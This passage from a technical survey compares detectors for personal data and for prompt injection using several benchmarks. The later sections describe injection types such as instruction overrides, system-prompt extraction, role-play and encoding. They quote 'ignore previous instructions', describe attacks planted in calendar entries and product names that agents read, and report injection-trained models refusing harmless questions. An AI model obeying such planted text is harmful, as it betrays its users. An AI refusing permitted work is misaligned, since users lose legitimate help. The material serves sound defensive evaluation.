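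Presidio finds only the types of data for which it has a recognizer. Its average F1 over the 51 types in *REDACT* was 0.063, about what a detector would get by scoring 1 on three types and 0 on the other 48. A regex can match card numbers because they have a fixed format, which religions and diagnoses lack. Privacy Filter also had difficulty with categories such as religion, and much of its recall on sensitive data came from its broad label for account and identity numbers.

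The résumé test avoided this problem because Yashwant and colleagues added a regex each for US street addresses, ZIP codes and labelled dates of birth, which Presidio had no suitable recognizers for. Without these regexes, their Presidio design could have leaked three of the nine values in every résumé.

Some of the types that Presidio missed entirely in *PIIBench* are not personal data. Of the 3,383 marked items in the test sample, 873 are accounting tags from company filings, for figures such as revenue and assets. Presidio scored zero on these, and also on organisations, companies, times and a miscellaneous category. Its overall recall was 12.7%, or about 430 items. Excluding those five categories raises its recall to about 22%, which is still poor.

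### Languages and unfamiliar names

Only 40 of the 1,000 *REDACT* records are in English, and a regex for a US identifier is of little use on the rest. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) combined regexes with an LLM for 13 pairs of language and country. They could reuse one pattern for internet addresses everywhere, but they needed a separate pattern for each country's national identity numbers.

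Presidio came last in all 25 languages, including English, so language alone does not explain the result. It loses less accuracy when it has an NER model for the right language. On customer-support messages, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* reports an F1 for Presidio of 0.430 in English, 0.414 in French, 0.367 in German and 0.366 in Spanish. For languages without a suitable model, Presidio either uses an English one or cannot search for names.

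Even in English, an NER model can miss a name if the writing differs from its training text. The tutoring company had used a customised version of Presidio to redact its conversations before sharing them, and the researchers found 159 names that it had missed. When they reproduced the failures with invented examples, Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia", and in "Hi Alex," but not in "Hi Alex" without the comma. Students often type this way, whereas the synthetic résumés capitalised every name.

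A name's origin can also affect error rates. *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* (Ji, Shen and colleagues) cites earlier research in which standard redaction tools made more errors on African and on Asian or Pacific names. Yashwant and colleagues included surnames such as Kowalczyk and Okafor for this reason. But the known-name rule removes the subject's surname whether or not the NER model recognises it, so most of these surnames did not test the model.

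A detector can also flag a name that identifies nobody in the conversation. In tutoring conversations, it might flag "Alex" in a word problem about apples, or "Newton" in "Newton's method", an example from Ji and colleagues. If a program then replaces each detected name with a realistic substitute, students may read about "the David method" instead.

### Numbers that look like identifiers

In the tutoring conversations, about 65% of the messages that the company's own system had redacted contained a redaction the researchers judged wrong. The system appears to have redacted the decimals in "9351 / 7 = 1335.8571" as a driver's licence number. The researchers used an LLM to fill in the redacted passages, checked samples of its work, and ran a standard version of Presidio, with a few added rules for school data, on the restored text. Most of Presidio's false alarms came from arithmetic.

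Presidio raised 3,386 false alarms for dates in a collection with only three or four real ones. These made up 78% of its false alarms, and another 344 were for driver's licence numbers. Its precision was 14% in passages full of mathematics and 35% elsewhere.

The problem was worse because personal data was rare in the collection, which has 1,995 marked items in 115,620 messages, or fewer than two per 100. Presidio raised almost four false alarms per 100 messages. The same rate would hardly affect precision on the résumés, each of which contained nine real values.

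The company could avoid most of these errors by switching off date detection. Presidio's precision would rise from 25% to about 60%, and at most four real dates would go undetected. The low score is therefore a fair measure of Presidio as the researchers configured it, but an operator who knows the text could get better results with the same tool.

An LLM can use the surrounding words to decide what a number means. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro which messages belonged to mathematical passages, it raised only 16 false alarms for dates. Its precision was 89%, and its recall of 76% was about the same as Presidio's. But in the mathematical passages it found only 62% of the personal data, compared with 72% for Presidio, so some of the gain in precision may have come from flagging less there.

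Rajgarhia and colleagues tested in stages how much context improves detection. They searched for more than 300 types of data, so several regexes often matched the same digits, and short patterns for ages or card security codes matched harmless numbers. Their first version, which used regexes for structured data and GPT-4o for names, addresses, usernames and passwords, had a weighted F1 of 0.511. Asking GPT-4o to choose between competing labels raised it to 0.585. They then removed matches inside longer ones, such as an age of 24 inside "24 Lincoln Avenue", and had GPT-4o check the remaining short numbers. These steps raised F1 to 0.657.

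### Labels and scoring rules

Some of the errors in these tests are disagreements about labels. SPY, a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations, marks only the personal data of the person asking, so correctly finding a doctor's name counts as a false alarm. For this reason, *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) gives only recall for SPY. By its figures, Presidio found about 80% of the names, 92% of the email addresses and two-thirds of the phone numbers. *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, which counts false alarms and requires exact positions, reports an F1 below 0.29 for Presidio on the same collection.

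*PIIBench* has a similar difficulty because its ten source datasets used different labels. Its "person" category includes gender, age, height and eye colour as well as names, while names from some sources have a separate label. A detector that marks one of these separately labelled names as a person can be scored as making both a false alarm and a miss.

Two results in *PIIBench* suggest that its scoring also missed some correct detections. Presidio's F1 for email addresses was only 0.13, although they are among the easiest items for a regex to find. Another detector, a model trained on the same kind of accounting tags that make up a quarter of the sample, had an overall recall of 2.1%, so it found at most 72 of the 873 tags, or 8%. *PIIBench* attributes the low scores to detectors that work only in the field they were trained for, but that cannot explain why this model missed most of the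 items in its own field. Errors in converting positions and labels between formats could explain it.

*REDACT* labels a full name three times, once as a whole and once each for the first and last name. A detector that marks "John Smith" as one person can miss two of these labels, even though redacting the text it marked would remove all three. Exact matching lowers Privacy Filter's F1 especially sharply, from 0.512 to 0.171. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, noticed that the tool sometimes includes the space before a name. The extra space exposes no personal data but fails an exact match, so it may account for part of the drop.

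### Synthetic text

Most of these benchmarks use invented text, because real personal data is hard to share and a program that inserts a phone number can record its exact position. But invented text can be easier than real text, as when the résumés all follow one template, or harder. *REDACT* deliberately includes rare ways of writing each type of data and gives every language an equal share of the records, so Presidio's F1 of 0.195 does not estimate how it would perform on an ordinary company's email.

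LLM-written text may also favor LLM detectors. *REDACT* warns that religion, health and sexual orientation tend to appear in generated text as distinctive words, which could inflate the LLMs' recall on sensitive data. The paper does not yet check whether the detectors rank in the same order on real text. It is also uncertain which items belong in the sensitive group. Human annotators agreed with 99% of the labels for type and position but only 90.5% of those for sensitivity, and their agreement on sensitivity was only modestly better than chance.

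The tutoring conversations are real, but an LLM classified the earlier redactions as correct or incorrect and generated the replacements for missing names. LLM detectors may score better partly because they classify personal data in a similar way to that LLM. This matters less for the false dates, since few readers would mistake a fraction for a date of birth.

### One detector with many scores

Tests of Privacy Filter show how much scores can vary for the same detector. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's own results, some counted by token (a word or part of a word that the model labels) and others by whole span.

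| Source | Text | Unit scored | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Bourcy and colleagues | PII-Masking-300k, synthetic, six languages | Tokens | 0.960 |
| de Bourcy and colleagues | The same | Spans | 0.926 |
| *OpenAI Privacy Filter* | 2,000 texts from the same collection | Exact spans | 0.855 |
| Sadani and Kumar | 100 synthetic forms supplied with the tool | Spans | 0.587 |
| de Bourcy and colleagues | SPY | Tokens | 0.545 |
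| *OpenAI Privacy Filter* | SPY, medical part | Exact spans | 0.464 |
| *REDACT* | 1,000 records, 25 languages | Any overlap | 0.512 |
| *REDACT* | The same | Exact spans | 0.171 |

OpenAI also reports a corrected score of 0.974 for the first test. Another model reviewed the items that Privacy Filter had flagged but the dataset had not marked, and judged about 10,000 of them to be real personal data. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them. The correction is reasonable, but it could only raise the score, because the review did not look for personal data that both the dataset and Privacy Filter had missed.

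Privacy Filter's score on SPY depends heavily on the choice of labels. After OpenAI trained the model further on 10% of SPY's training examples, its F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.962. This training taught it to mark only the questioner's data and to recognise SPY's unusual account numbers. A company with its own definition of personal data could expect a similar mismatch at first, and perhaps a similar improvement after training the model on some of its own labelled text.

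Scores also vary with the kind of document. *RedactionBench* (2026) gives Privacy Filter a mean score of 0.78 on academic text, 0.62 on code and 0.23 on logs. Context may be part of the reason, since logs often contain values with no phrase to identify them. In OpenAI's tests, the tool found 32% of phone numbers that appeared alone, 92% when a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came first, and 57% when the phrase came afterwards.

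The scores conflict most for non-Latin scripts. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.88 in Arabic and 0.90 in Russian. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* reports 0.04 for Persian, which uses the Arabic script, and 0.03 for Ukrainian. These lower scores cover only people's names, in news and encyclopedia-style text. Such text often names public figures, whom the tool is designed to leave alone. That may explain why it scored only 0.40 even in English, but not why its English score was ten times its Persian score. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* suggests that the most likely cause is a shortage of training text in some scripts, though it could not test this.

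On the forms that came with the tool, Sadani and Kumar measured a recall of 63%. Non-English addresses were the largest group of misses, and dates accounted for 45% of the false alarms. Sadani and Kumar also searched the redacted versions of similar forms for the original values and found 25% still there, compared with the 37% that the recall would suggest. Redaction can remove a value even if the detector gets its boundaries or category wrong.

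### Which error a service can afford

Minko and colleagues built PII-Bench, a Russian benchmark that accounts for differences between services in which type of error is worse. Seven of its nine domains cover settings such as banking, recruitment and telephone support, where customers often give personal data and a miss is worse than a false alarm. The other two, chats and longer dialogues, represent general conversation, where personal data is rarer and false alarms annoy users more.

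The tutoring test illustrates the choice, because the researchers also ran Presidio with a transformer, a larger type of NER model. Recall rose from 74.7% to 78.1%, while precision fell from 25.4% to 23.0%. On the whole collection, that means about 70 more correct detections and 840 more false alarms. The difference in recall is within sampling error, but if it is real, the transformer is better whenever a miss does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. That trade-off might suit a bank but not a chat service. The first model has the higher F1, 0.379 to 0.355, but F1 doesn't account for how harmful each kind of error is to a particular user.

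PII-Bench reports F1 for every domain, so its scores do not reflect the preferences that its domains represent. Half of its general conversations contain personal data, far more than in the ordinary chats they are meant to imitate, so a detector's precision would be lower in those chats.

### Where patterns do well

PII-Bench also provides some of the best evidence for hand-written rules. Minko and colleagues compared several models, and the table shows their fixed rules alongside the largest model they trained, GLiNER Guard Omni, running without rules.

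| Type of data | F1, fixed rules | F1, learned model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100 | 100 |
| API token or recovery key | 100 | 66.7 |
| Bank card number | 95.5 | 69.4 |
| Social insurance number | 95.5 | 75.5 |
| Taxpayer number | 88.0 | 96.6 |
| Phone number | 60.4 | 87.2 |
| Passport number | 49.6 | 60.6 |

The rules did best where the format is nearly fixed. They did much worse on phone numbers, which people write in many ways. Each score is based on only 70 texts, all containing the type of data being tested, so the table is little help in estimating false alarms on clean text. The same team wrote the rules and the benchmark, which may have made the rules fit unusually well. A company that writes rules for its own records has the same advantage, as long as the formats don't change.

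Yashwant and colleagues used this kind of local knowledge to prevent false alarms. Their ZIP code rule accepts five digits only after a two-letter state code, and their date-of-birth rule requires "DOB" or "Date of birth" before the date, so an employment year such as 2021 stays in the résumé. The date-of-birth rule would miss "born on 17 April 1991", but its author can predict that by reading the rule.

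LLMs are less predictable than regexes. Rajgarhia and colleagues found that GPT-4o, used alone, formatted its answers inconsistently and sometimes invented data types that were not on their list. A regex gives the same result on the same text every time, and a developer can see which rule caused a match.

Patterns also run quickly. The regexes took a fifth of a millisecond per résumé, and the fastest design with NER took about 67 times as long, or about 13 milliseconds. Sadani and Kumar needed about a second to run Privacy Filter on 512 tokens without a graphics processor. The extra milliseconds for NER hardly matter to a service that waits nine seconds for an LLM, but they matter more to a company that scans years of stored email. Load time matters to a company that starts a new process for each request, because Presidio took five seconds to load and the regexes took less than a millisecond.

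Yashwant and colleagues recommend NER for names and regexes for everything with a fixed format. They also recommend falling back to regexes alone when the NER model does not start, since letting some names through is better than sending every text unredacted.

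## Benchmark tests of prompt-injection detectors

Shire and Kim included a keyword and regex detector in PIDS-Bench as a baseline for the learned classifiers. On the ordinary test data, everything it flagged was a real injection (100% precision), but it caught only 3.5% of the injections, or about 72 out of 2,070. On 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related topics, it raised 337 false alarms, a rate of 22.9%.

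### How one rule list makes both errors

The rules match four kinds of text: phrases that override earlier instructions, attempts to extract the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), requests to play a role, and signs of encoding. A single match triggers a flag.

Like the simple rule for "ignore previous instructions", these rules miss reworded attacks but match harmless text that quotes or explains the standard attack wordings. They raised no false alarms on the ordinary harmless prompts because those prompts come from general collections of questions and instructions, which rarely mention such attacks. The perfect precision therefore reflects the choice of harmless prompts more than the rules' ability to tell attacks from harmless text.

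The detector flagged harmless security prompts at about six times the rate at which it flagged real injections. If all of a service's harmless prompts were like these, a flag would be evidence that a prompt was harmless.

The very low recall is partly due to this particular list. Shire and Kim used a separate set of rules to sort the attacks by type and classed 29% of them as direct overrides, so the detector's own override patterns must be much narrower. A longer list would catch more attacks but would probably also flag more harmless text. Shire and Kim describe their list as a lower bound and did not try to improve it.

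### What PIDS-Bench contains

The main collection has 35,000 prompts, which Shire and Kim divided into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for choosing thresholds and 3,918 for testing. They kept all paraphrases of a prompt in the same part, so a classifier could not score well by recognising a reworded training example. Five "stress sets" test specific weaknesses. One contains the harmless security prompts, and the others contain disguised attacks, a balanced mix of attack types, texts from specialist fields, and prompts in unusual formats.

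Of the 1,472 harmless security prompts, 872 come from three public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. Shire and Kim selected these by topic, without checking whether any detector flagged them. They wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks as closely as possible without containing one. The first author checked 200 of the prompts and judged 197 to be harmless. A second reviewer, who could not see those labels, agreed on all but one, so mislabelled attacks can explain very few of the false alarms.

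Shire and Kim trained three classifiers. The simplest gives each word and word pair a weight, then adds up the weights. The other two, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, are pretrained language models that take word order and context into account. The table compares them with four ready-made detectors at a threshold of 0.5 or the detector's own default.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | False alarms, public security prompts | False alarms, specially written prompts |
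|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

DeBERTa-v3 flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31.4% of the public harmless prompts about security. Its F1 of 0.988 does not reflect this difference because the ordinary test contains few such prompts. PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard raised fewer false alarms but caught only 37% and 42% of the injections, respectively. ProtectAI v2 had the best combination of recall (86%) and false-positive rate (8.3%) on the public prompts.

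Shire and Kim warn that the stress sets show what a detector is sensitive to and do not estimate its false-positive rate in use. That rate depends on how often people write such prompts. If one harmless prompt in 100 resembled the public security prompts, DeBERTa-v3's overall false-positive rate would rise from 1.2% to 1.5%. At a security company's help desk, where half of the harmless prompts might resemble them, the rate would be about 16%.

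Other subjects can also cause false positives. The word-weight classifier flagged a quarter of the harmless legal texts, which came from the European Court of Human Rights, but none of the harmless medical texts.

### Why changing the threshold did not solve the problem

None of the three classifiers Shire and Kim trained had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher on the ordinary test while flagging no more than 10% of the public security prompts. With F1 held at 0.95, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3, 24.1% for the word-weight classifier and 27.7% for DistilBERT. They trained each classifier five times from different random starting points, and the best single run flagged 12.3% of the security prompts.

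A higher threshold helps only if the false alarms score lower than the attacks. In one run of DeBERTa-v3, 32% of the harmless security prompts scored 0.9 or higher and 63% scored 0.1 or lower, with very few in between. A threshold high enough to let the high-scoring group through would also let many real attacks through. Shire and Kim also rescaled the scores to make them more accurate as probabilities, but this could not separate the false alarms from the attacks because it left the prompts in the same order.

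The result depends on the F1 target, which requires a recall of at least 90.5% even with no false alarms. A service that can tolerate more misses can limit false alarms more easily. When Shire and Kim chose the threshold using the correct answers, DistilBERT could keep its false-positive rate on the whole security set to 5% with a recall of 79%. ProtectAI v2 already met the 10% target on the public prompts, but its F1 reached only 0.929 after they tuned its threshold.

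### Why extra training helped only on some prompts

Shire and Kim then retrained the two language models on data that also included 419 harmless security prompts, written in much the same style as the 600 in the stress set.

| Classifier | Prompts tested | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Specially written | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Public | 31.4% | 31.0% |
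| DistilBERT | Specially written | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT | Public | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The problem almost disappeared on the specially written prompts but hardly changed on the public ones. DistilBERT's improvement on the public prompts could be due to chance, since its results varied between training runs. Using 100 extra examples instead of 419 made no clear difference to the results on the public prompts.

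The classifiers probably learned to recognise the style of the new examples without learning the general difference between discussing an attack and making one. If the benchmark had contained only the specially written prompts, the extra training would have appeared to solve the problem. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples that resembled the public prompts, so a company that retrains a classifier on false alarms from its own traffic might get better results.

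### Trigger words and NotInject

The best-known test for false alarms caused by trigger words is NotInject, which Hao Li and Xiaogeng Liu introduced in 2024 along with their own detector, InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard. NotInject contains 339 harmless prompts, each with one, two or three words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore", so every flag is a false alarm. Li and Liu argued that classifiers learn to treat these words as signs of an attack, and they trained their detector to rely on them less. According to Shire and Kim, Li and Liu also cautioned that prompts built around trigger words may understate the false-alarm problem on more realistic text.

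In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent guard models on NotInject. The table below gives their false-positive rates, with 113 prompts per column.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
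| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

Two models raised no false alarms on NotInject, which is consistent with a true rate on such prompts of up to about 0.9%. A detector that never flagged anything would get the same result. The two models are meant to detect harmful content, such as requests for help with violence, and Lek and colleagues do not report how many injections they catch.

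Certain words also trigger false alarms in guard models for harmful content. Lek and colleagues tested such models on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged 12% of these prompts, and WildGuard flagged 23%. They designed LLaDA-Guard to reduce such errors by comparing how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the words of a text, whereas most guards predict a label from the text.

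Detectors built for prompt injection did much worse on NotInject. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five of these detectors on its prompts with three trigger words, then again with those words removed.

| Detector | False alarms with trigger words | False alarms without |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
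| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words caused most of PromptGuard 2's false alarms and more than half of ProtectAI v2's. They made almost no difference to Deepset, which also flagged 66% of ordinary harmless prompts. Li and colleagues report that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure comes from comparing prompts containing three trigger words with a different collection of prompts. The removal test is better evidence because it changes only the trigger words. Its largest effect is 30 percentage points.

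### Position, format and topic

Li and colleagues also tested whether a question's position in the prompt affects how often a model refuses it. Instead of separate classifiers, they used LLMs fine-tuned to resist injections. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model refused each. On a general-knowledge test, a version of Llama 3 trained with a method called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original model refused 0.5% of the first and 4% of the second.

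The models had learned to treat whatever comes last as suspect, probably because training examples often put the attack after the legitimate text. A classifier trained on similar examples could learn the same shortcut, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

Shire and Kim found that format affects classifiers. They took harmless prompts from their security set and changed only the presentation. DeBERTa-v3 had flagged 38% of the whole security set in its original form. It flagged 72% of the harmless prompts when they were wrapped in JSON, a data format that software tools often return, and 92% when they began with a line that looked like part of a system prompt.

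The evidence on the effect of topic is weaker. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on three sets of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, which differ from the text used to train the defences. StruQ reduced Llama 3's average accuracy from 31.6% to 12.8%. But they did not test questions on familiar topics for comparison, so the training may have made the model worse at answering questions on any topic.

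### Holding out a whole dataset

Most classifiers are tested on texts from the same sources as their training data. In PIDS-Bench, for example, the ordinary test set shares its sources with the training set, although the individual prompts differ. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this flatters the results. He combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts and trained a classifier on all but one, tested it on the one he had left out, and repeated this for each dataset. (He merged two very similar datasets, so there were 17 rounds.)

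He measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On the internal signals of Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's AUC was 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they came from different datasets. The chance of scoring a harmless text above an attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four LLMs, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

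Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a classifier can label their texts correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from. Fomin showed that this is easy by training another classifier to name the source dataset, which it did correctly up to 96.6% of the time.

On harmless business emails from the Enron collection, the false-positive rate was 0.8% when the training data included other Enron messages and 17.4% when it did not. The two rates come from different samples of the collection, but sampling cannot plausibly explain so large a gap. Recall was also unpredictable. With the same training method, the classifier caught 98.9% of attacks in one held-out dataset when it used Llama's internal signals and none when it used a small Qwen model's.

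The drop may be larger or smaller for an ordinary injection detector, because these classifiers need access to the internals of an LLM and the attacks include jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as injections. Fomin also ran two ready-made text classifiers on his collection. ProtectAI v2 flagged 4.2% of the harmless texts but caught only 8% of the indirect injections. Deepset caught 99.8% of the attacks but flagged 82.4% of the harmless texts.

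### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all harmless traffic. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that most of this range is irrelevant, because attacks are so rare that only a detector with a very low false-positive rate is usable. They therefore measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate. For a rate of 0.1%, they set the threshold so that one harmless text in 1,000 scores above it, then measure the share of attacks that score above it.

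Their benchmark contains harmless chatbot messages, harmless application requests, and application requests with an injected instruction. They fine-tuned several language models on some datasets and tested them on others, using a sample of about 24,000 texts.

| Detector | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
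| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa-v3 | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

PromptGuard has a higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The two PromptShield models differ by only 0.022 in AUC, yet the larger one catches twice as many attacks. PromptGuard's recall at a false-positive rate of 1% is 12.8% here, whereas Meta, which makes it, reported 71% at that rate on its own test data.

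PromptShield had an advantage in this comparison because Jacob and colleagues trained it on attacks built from the same templates as many of the test attacks, though with different source texts and linking phrases. They also set every detector's threshold on the test data, and they say they should have used separate data. The strictest threshold, set for a 0.05% false-positive rate, depends on at most a dozen false alarms.

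Even so, a stricter setting can raise a good detector's precision. With one injection in 10,000 inputs, PromptShield's larger model would have a precision of about 0.9% at the 1% setting and 6% at the 0.1% setting, but its miss rate rises from 5% to 35%.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) also measured recall at fixed false-positive rates, and included simple word-based methods. They trained on 694 prompts and tested on four collections. One of their classifiers uses word weights, and another adds keyword flags for explicit signs of an attack, such as references to the system prompt or phrases that reject earlier rules. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

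| Test collection | Word weights | Word weights and keyword flags | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 27.6% | 28.3% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 11.1% | 11.0% | 43.6% | 33.7% |
| Injections and NotInject prompts | 23.2% | 1.1% | 11.1% | 35.2% |
| Qualifire injection benchmark | 3.8% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

On the Qualifire benchmark, none of these four classifiers caught more than a tenth of the attacks. The keyword flags made little difference on the first two collections but cut recall to almost zero when the harmless texts came from NotInject. The classifier had probably learned to weight the flags heavily because few of its 190 harmless training prompts triggered them. Harmless prompts in NotInject also triggered them, so the threshold had to rise above the scores of most real attacks.

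The best detector on the NotInject collection also depends on the measure. Word weights had the highest macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless texts, at 0.81 compared with 0.73 for DeBERTa. DeBERTa caught more attacks at the 1% setting, but its recall had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across three training samples. That setting allows only three false alarms among the 339 harmless prompts, so small changes in a few scores can change recall a lot.

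### Do learned classifiers escape the weakness of patterns?

Learned classifiers clearly find more attacks than rules do. Shire and Kim's classifiers caught about 98% of the injections in the ordinary test, compared with 3.5% for the rules. But many of the classifiers' false alarms have the same cause as a keyword list's.

This is easiest to see in the word-weight classifier, because anyone can read its weights. Words such as "disregard", "system", "instructions" and "hidden" count strongly towards classifying a prompt as an attack. Shire and Kim found words associated with overriding instructions in 22.7% of the harmless public prompts. When a user asked for help writing a system prompt that would resist attacks, the classifier scored the request 0.85.

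DeBERTa-v3's weights are much harder to interpret, but its errors follow a similar pattern. It flagged 59% of the public security prompts that contained an instruction such as "act as" or "imagine you are", compared with 25% of the others. Role-play instructions are common in both harmless prompts and attacks. The source of a prompt still made a difference after Shire and Kim accounted for phrasing. They consider reliance on surface features a plausible but unproven explanation for the language models' errors.

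The removal test by Li and colleagues is more direct evidence that at least two classifiers, PromptGuard 2 and ProtectAI v2, behave much like keyword rules. Removing a few words reversed many of their decisions. A classifier is best understood as a large set of soft patterns. Unlike a keyword rule, it weighs each word alongside the rest of the text, so one suspicious word need not be decisive.

Soft patterns are harder to repair than keyword lists, where a developer can delete a phrase that causes false alarms. When Fomin removed 14 features that his classifier seemed to use as shortcuts, AUC changed by only 0.1 percentage points because other features made up for them.

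Larger models may rely less on such cues. Jacob and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was 7.6% for the smallest model, which has 61 million parameters, and 94.8% for the largest, which has 8 billion. Larger models did not always do better, since one with 223 million parameters beat one with 751 million. Jacob and colleagues did not test the models on prompts like those in NotInject, so the higher recall does not show that the largest model can tell an attack from a discussion of one.

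More careful rules can also be combined with a classifier. Akinrele and Gowda built a scoring system that adds 3.6 points for a phrase that overrides earlier instructions and subtracts a point if the text appears to be discussing prompt injection. Adding its detailed scores to RoBERTa raised recall on the NotInject collection from 11% to 28% at the 1% setting, although macro-F1 fell slightly. But the subtraction applies only when the text contains no override phrase, so a security newsletter that quotes "ignore previous instructions" as a warning would still get the full 3.6 points.

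## Replay tests on the tool outputs that agents read

An agent's detector mostly scans text that software produces, such as database records, search results and one-line confirmations. In October 2026, Zhuowen Liu tested fifteen learned injection detectors on this kind of text in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. In one task, a user asks an agent to change a password and pay a bill, and the password tool returns "Password updated." PIGuard gave this output the highest possible score, 1.00, although it contained no instruction.

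### How replay produces reliable labels

If testers collect outputs from a running agent, somebody has to check each one for an injection. Liu avoided this by using two sets of simulated tasks that come with a list of the correct tool calls. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 97 tasks in a simulated office, chat workspace, travel agency and bank. The other set, τ-bench, has 675 customer service tasks for a retailer and an airline.

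Liu ran the listed calls on the simulated databases and saved the tools' outputs, 339 from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. No LLM took part and the databases contained no attacks, so every output was harmless.

To get outputs with injections, Liu put attacks in the places where AgentDojo lets an outsider write, such as calendar event descriptions, and ran the same calls again. Any output that differed from its clean version contained an attack. τ-bench has no such places, so Liu added attacks to product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

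Liu had first tried to label the outputs by searching them for the text of the attack. This failed because AgentDojo breaks long text across lines, so the strings no longer matched. The search labelled every output with one common type of attack as harmless, so a detector that correctly flagged one would have appeared to raise a false alarm.

### From flagged outputs to stopped tasks

Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged at least one of its harmless outputs. The table shows results at each detector's default threshold. The "expected" column applies the formula for accumulating errors to AgentDojo's average of 3.5 outputs per task, assuming errors are independent.

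| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Expected | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 99% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 74% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 71% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 34.0% | 36% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
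| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 32% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 21% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 12% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| TestSavant | 3.2% | 10.3% | 11% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 7.2% | 7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
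| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The formula's estimate is within four percentage points of the measured rate for every detector except Prompt Guard 1 and PIGuard, which would stop fewer tasks than the formula predicts. Differences in task length make the estimate too high, because a long task can contain many false alarms but can stop only once, and some AgentDojo tasks need as many as 18 calls. Any clustering of errors would also make the estimate too high.

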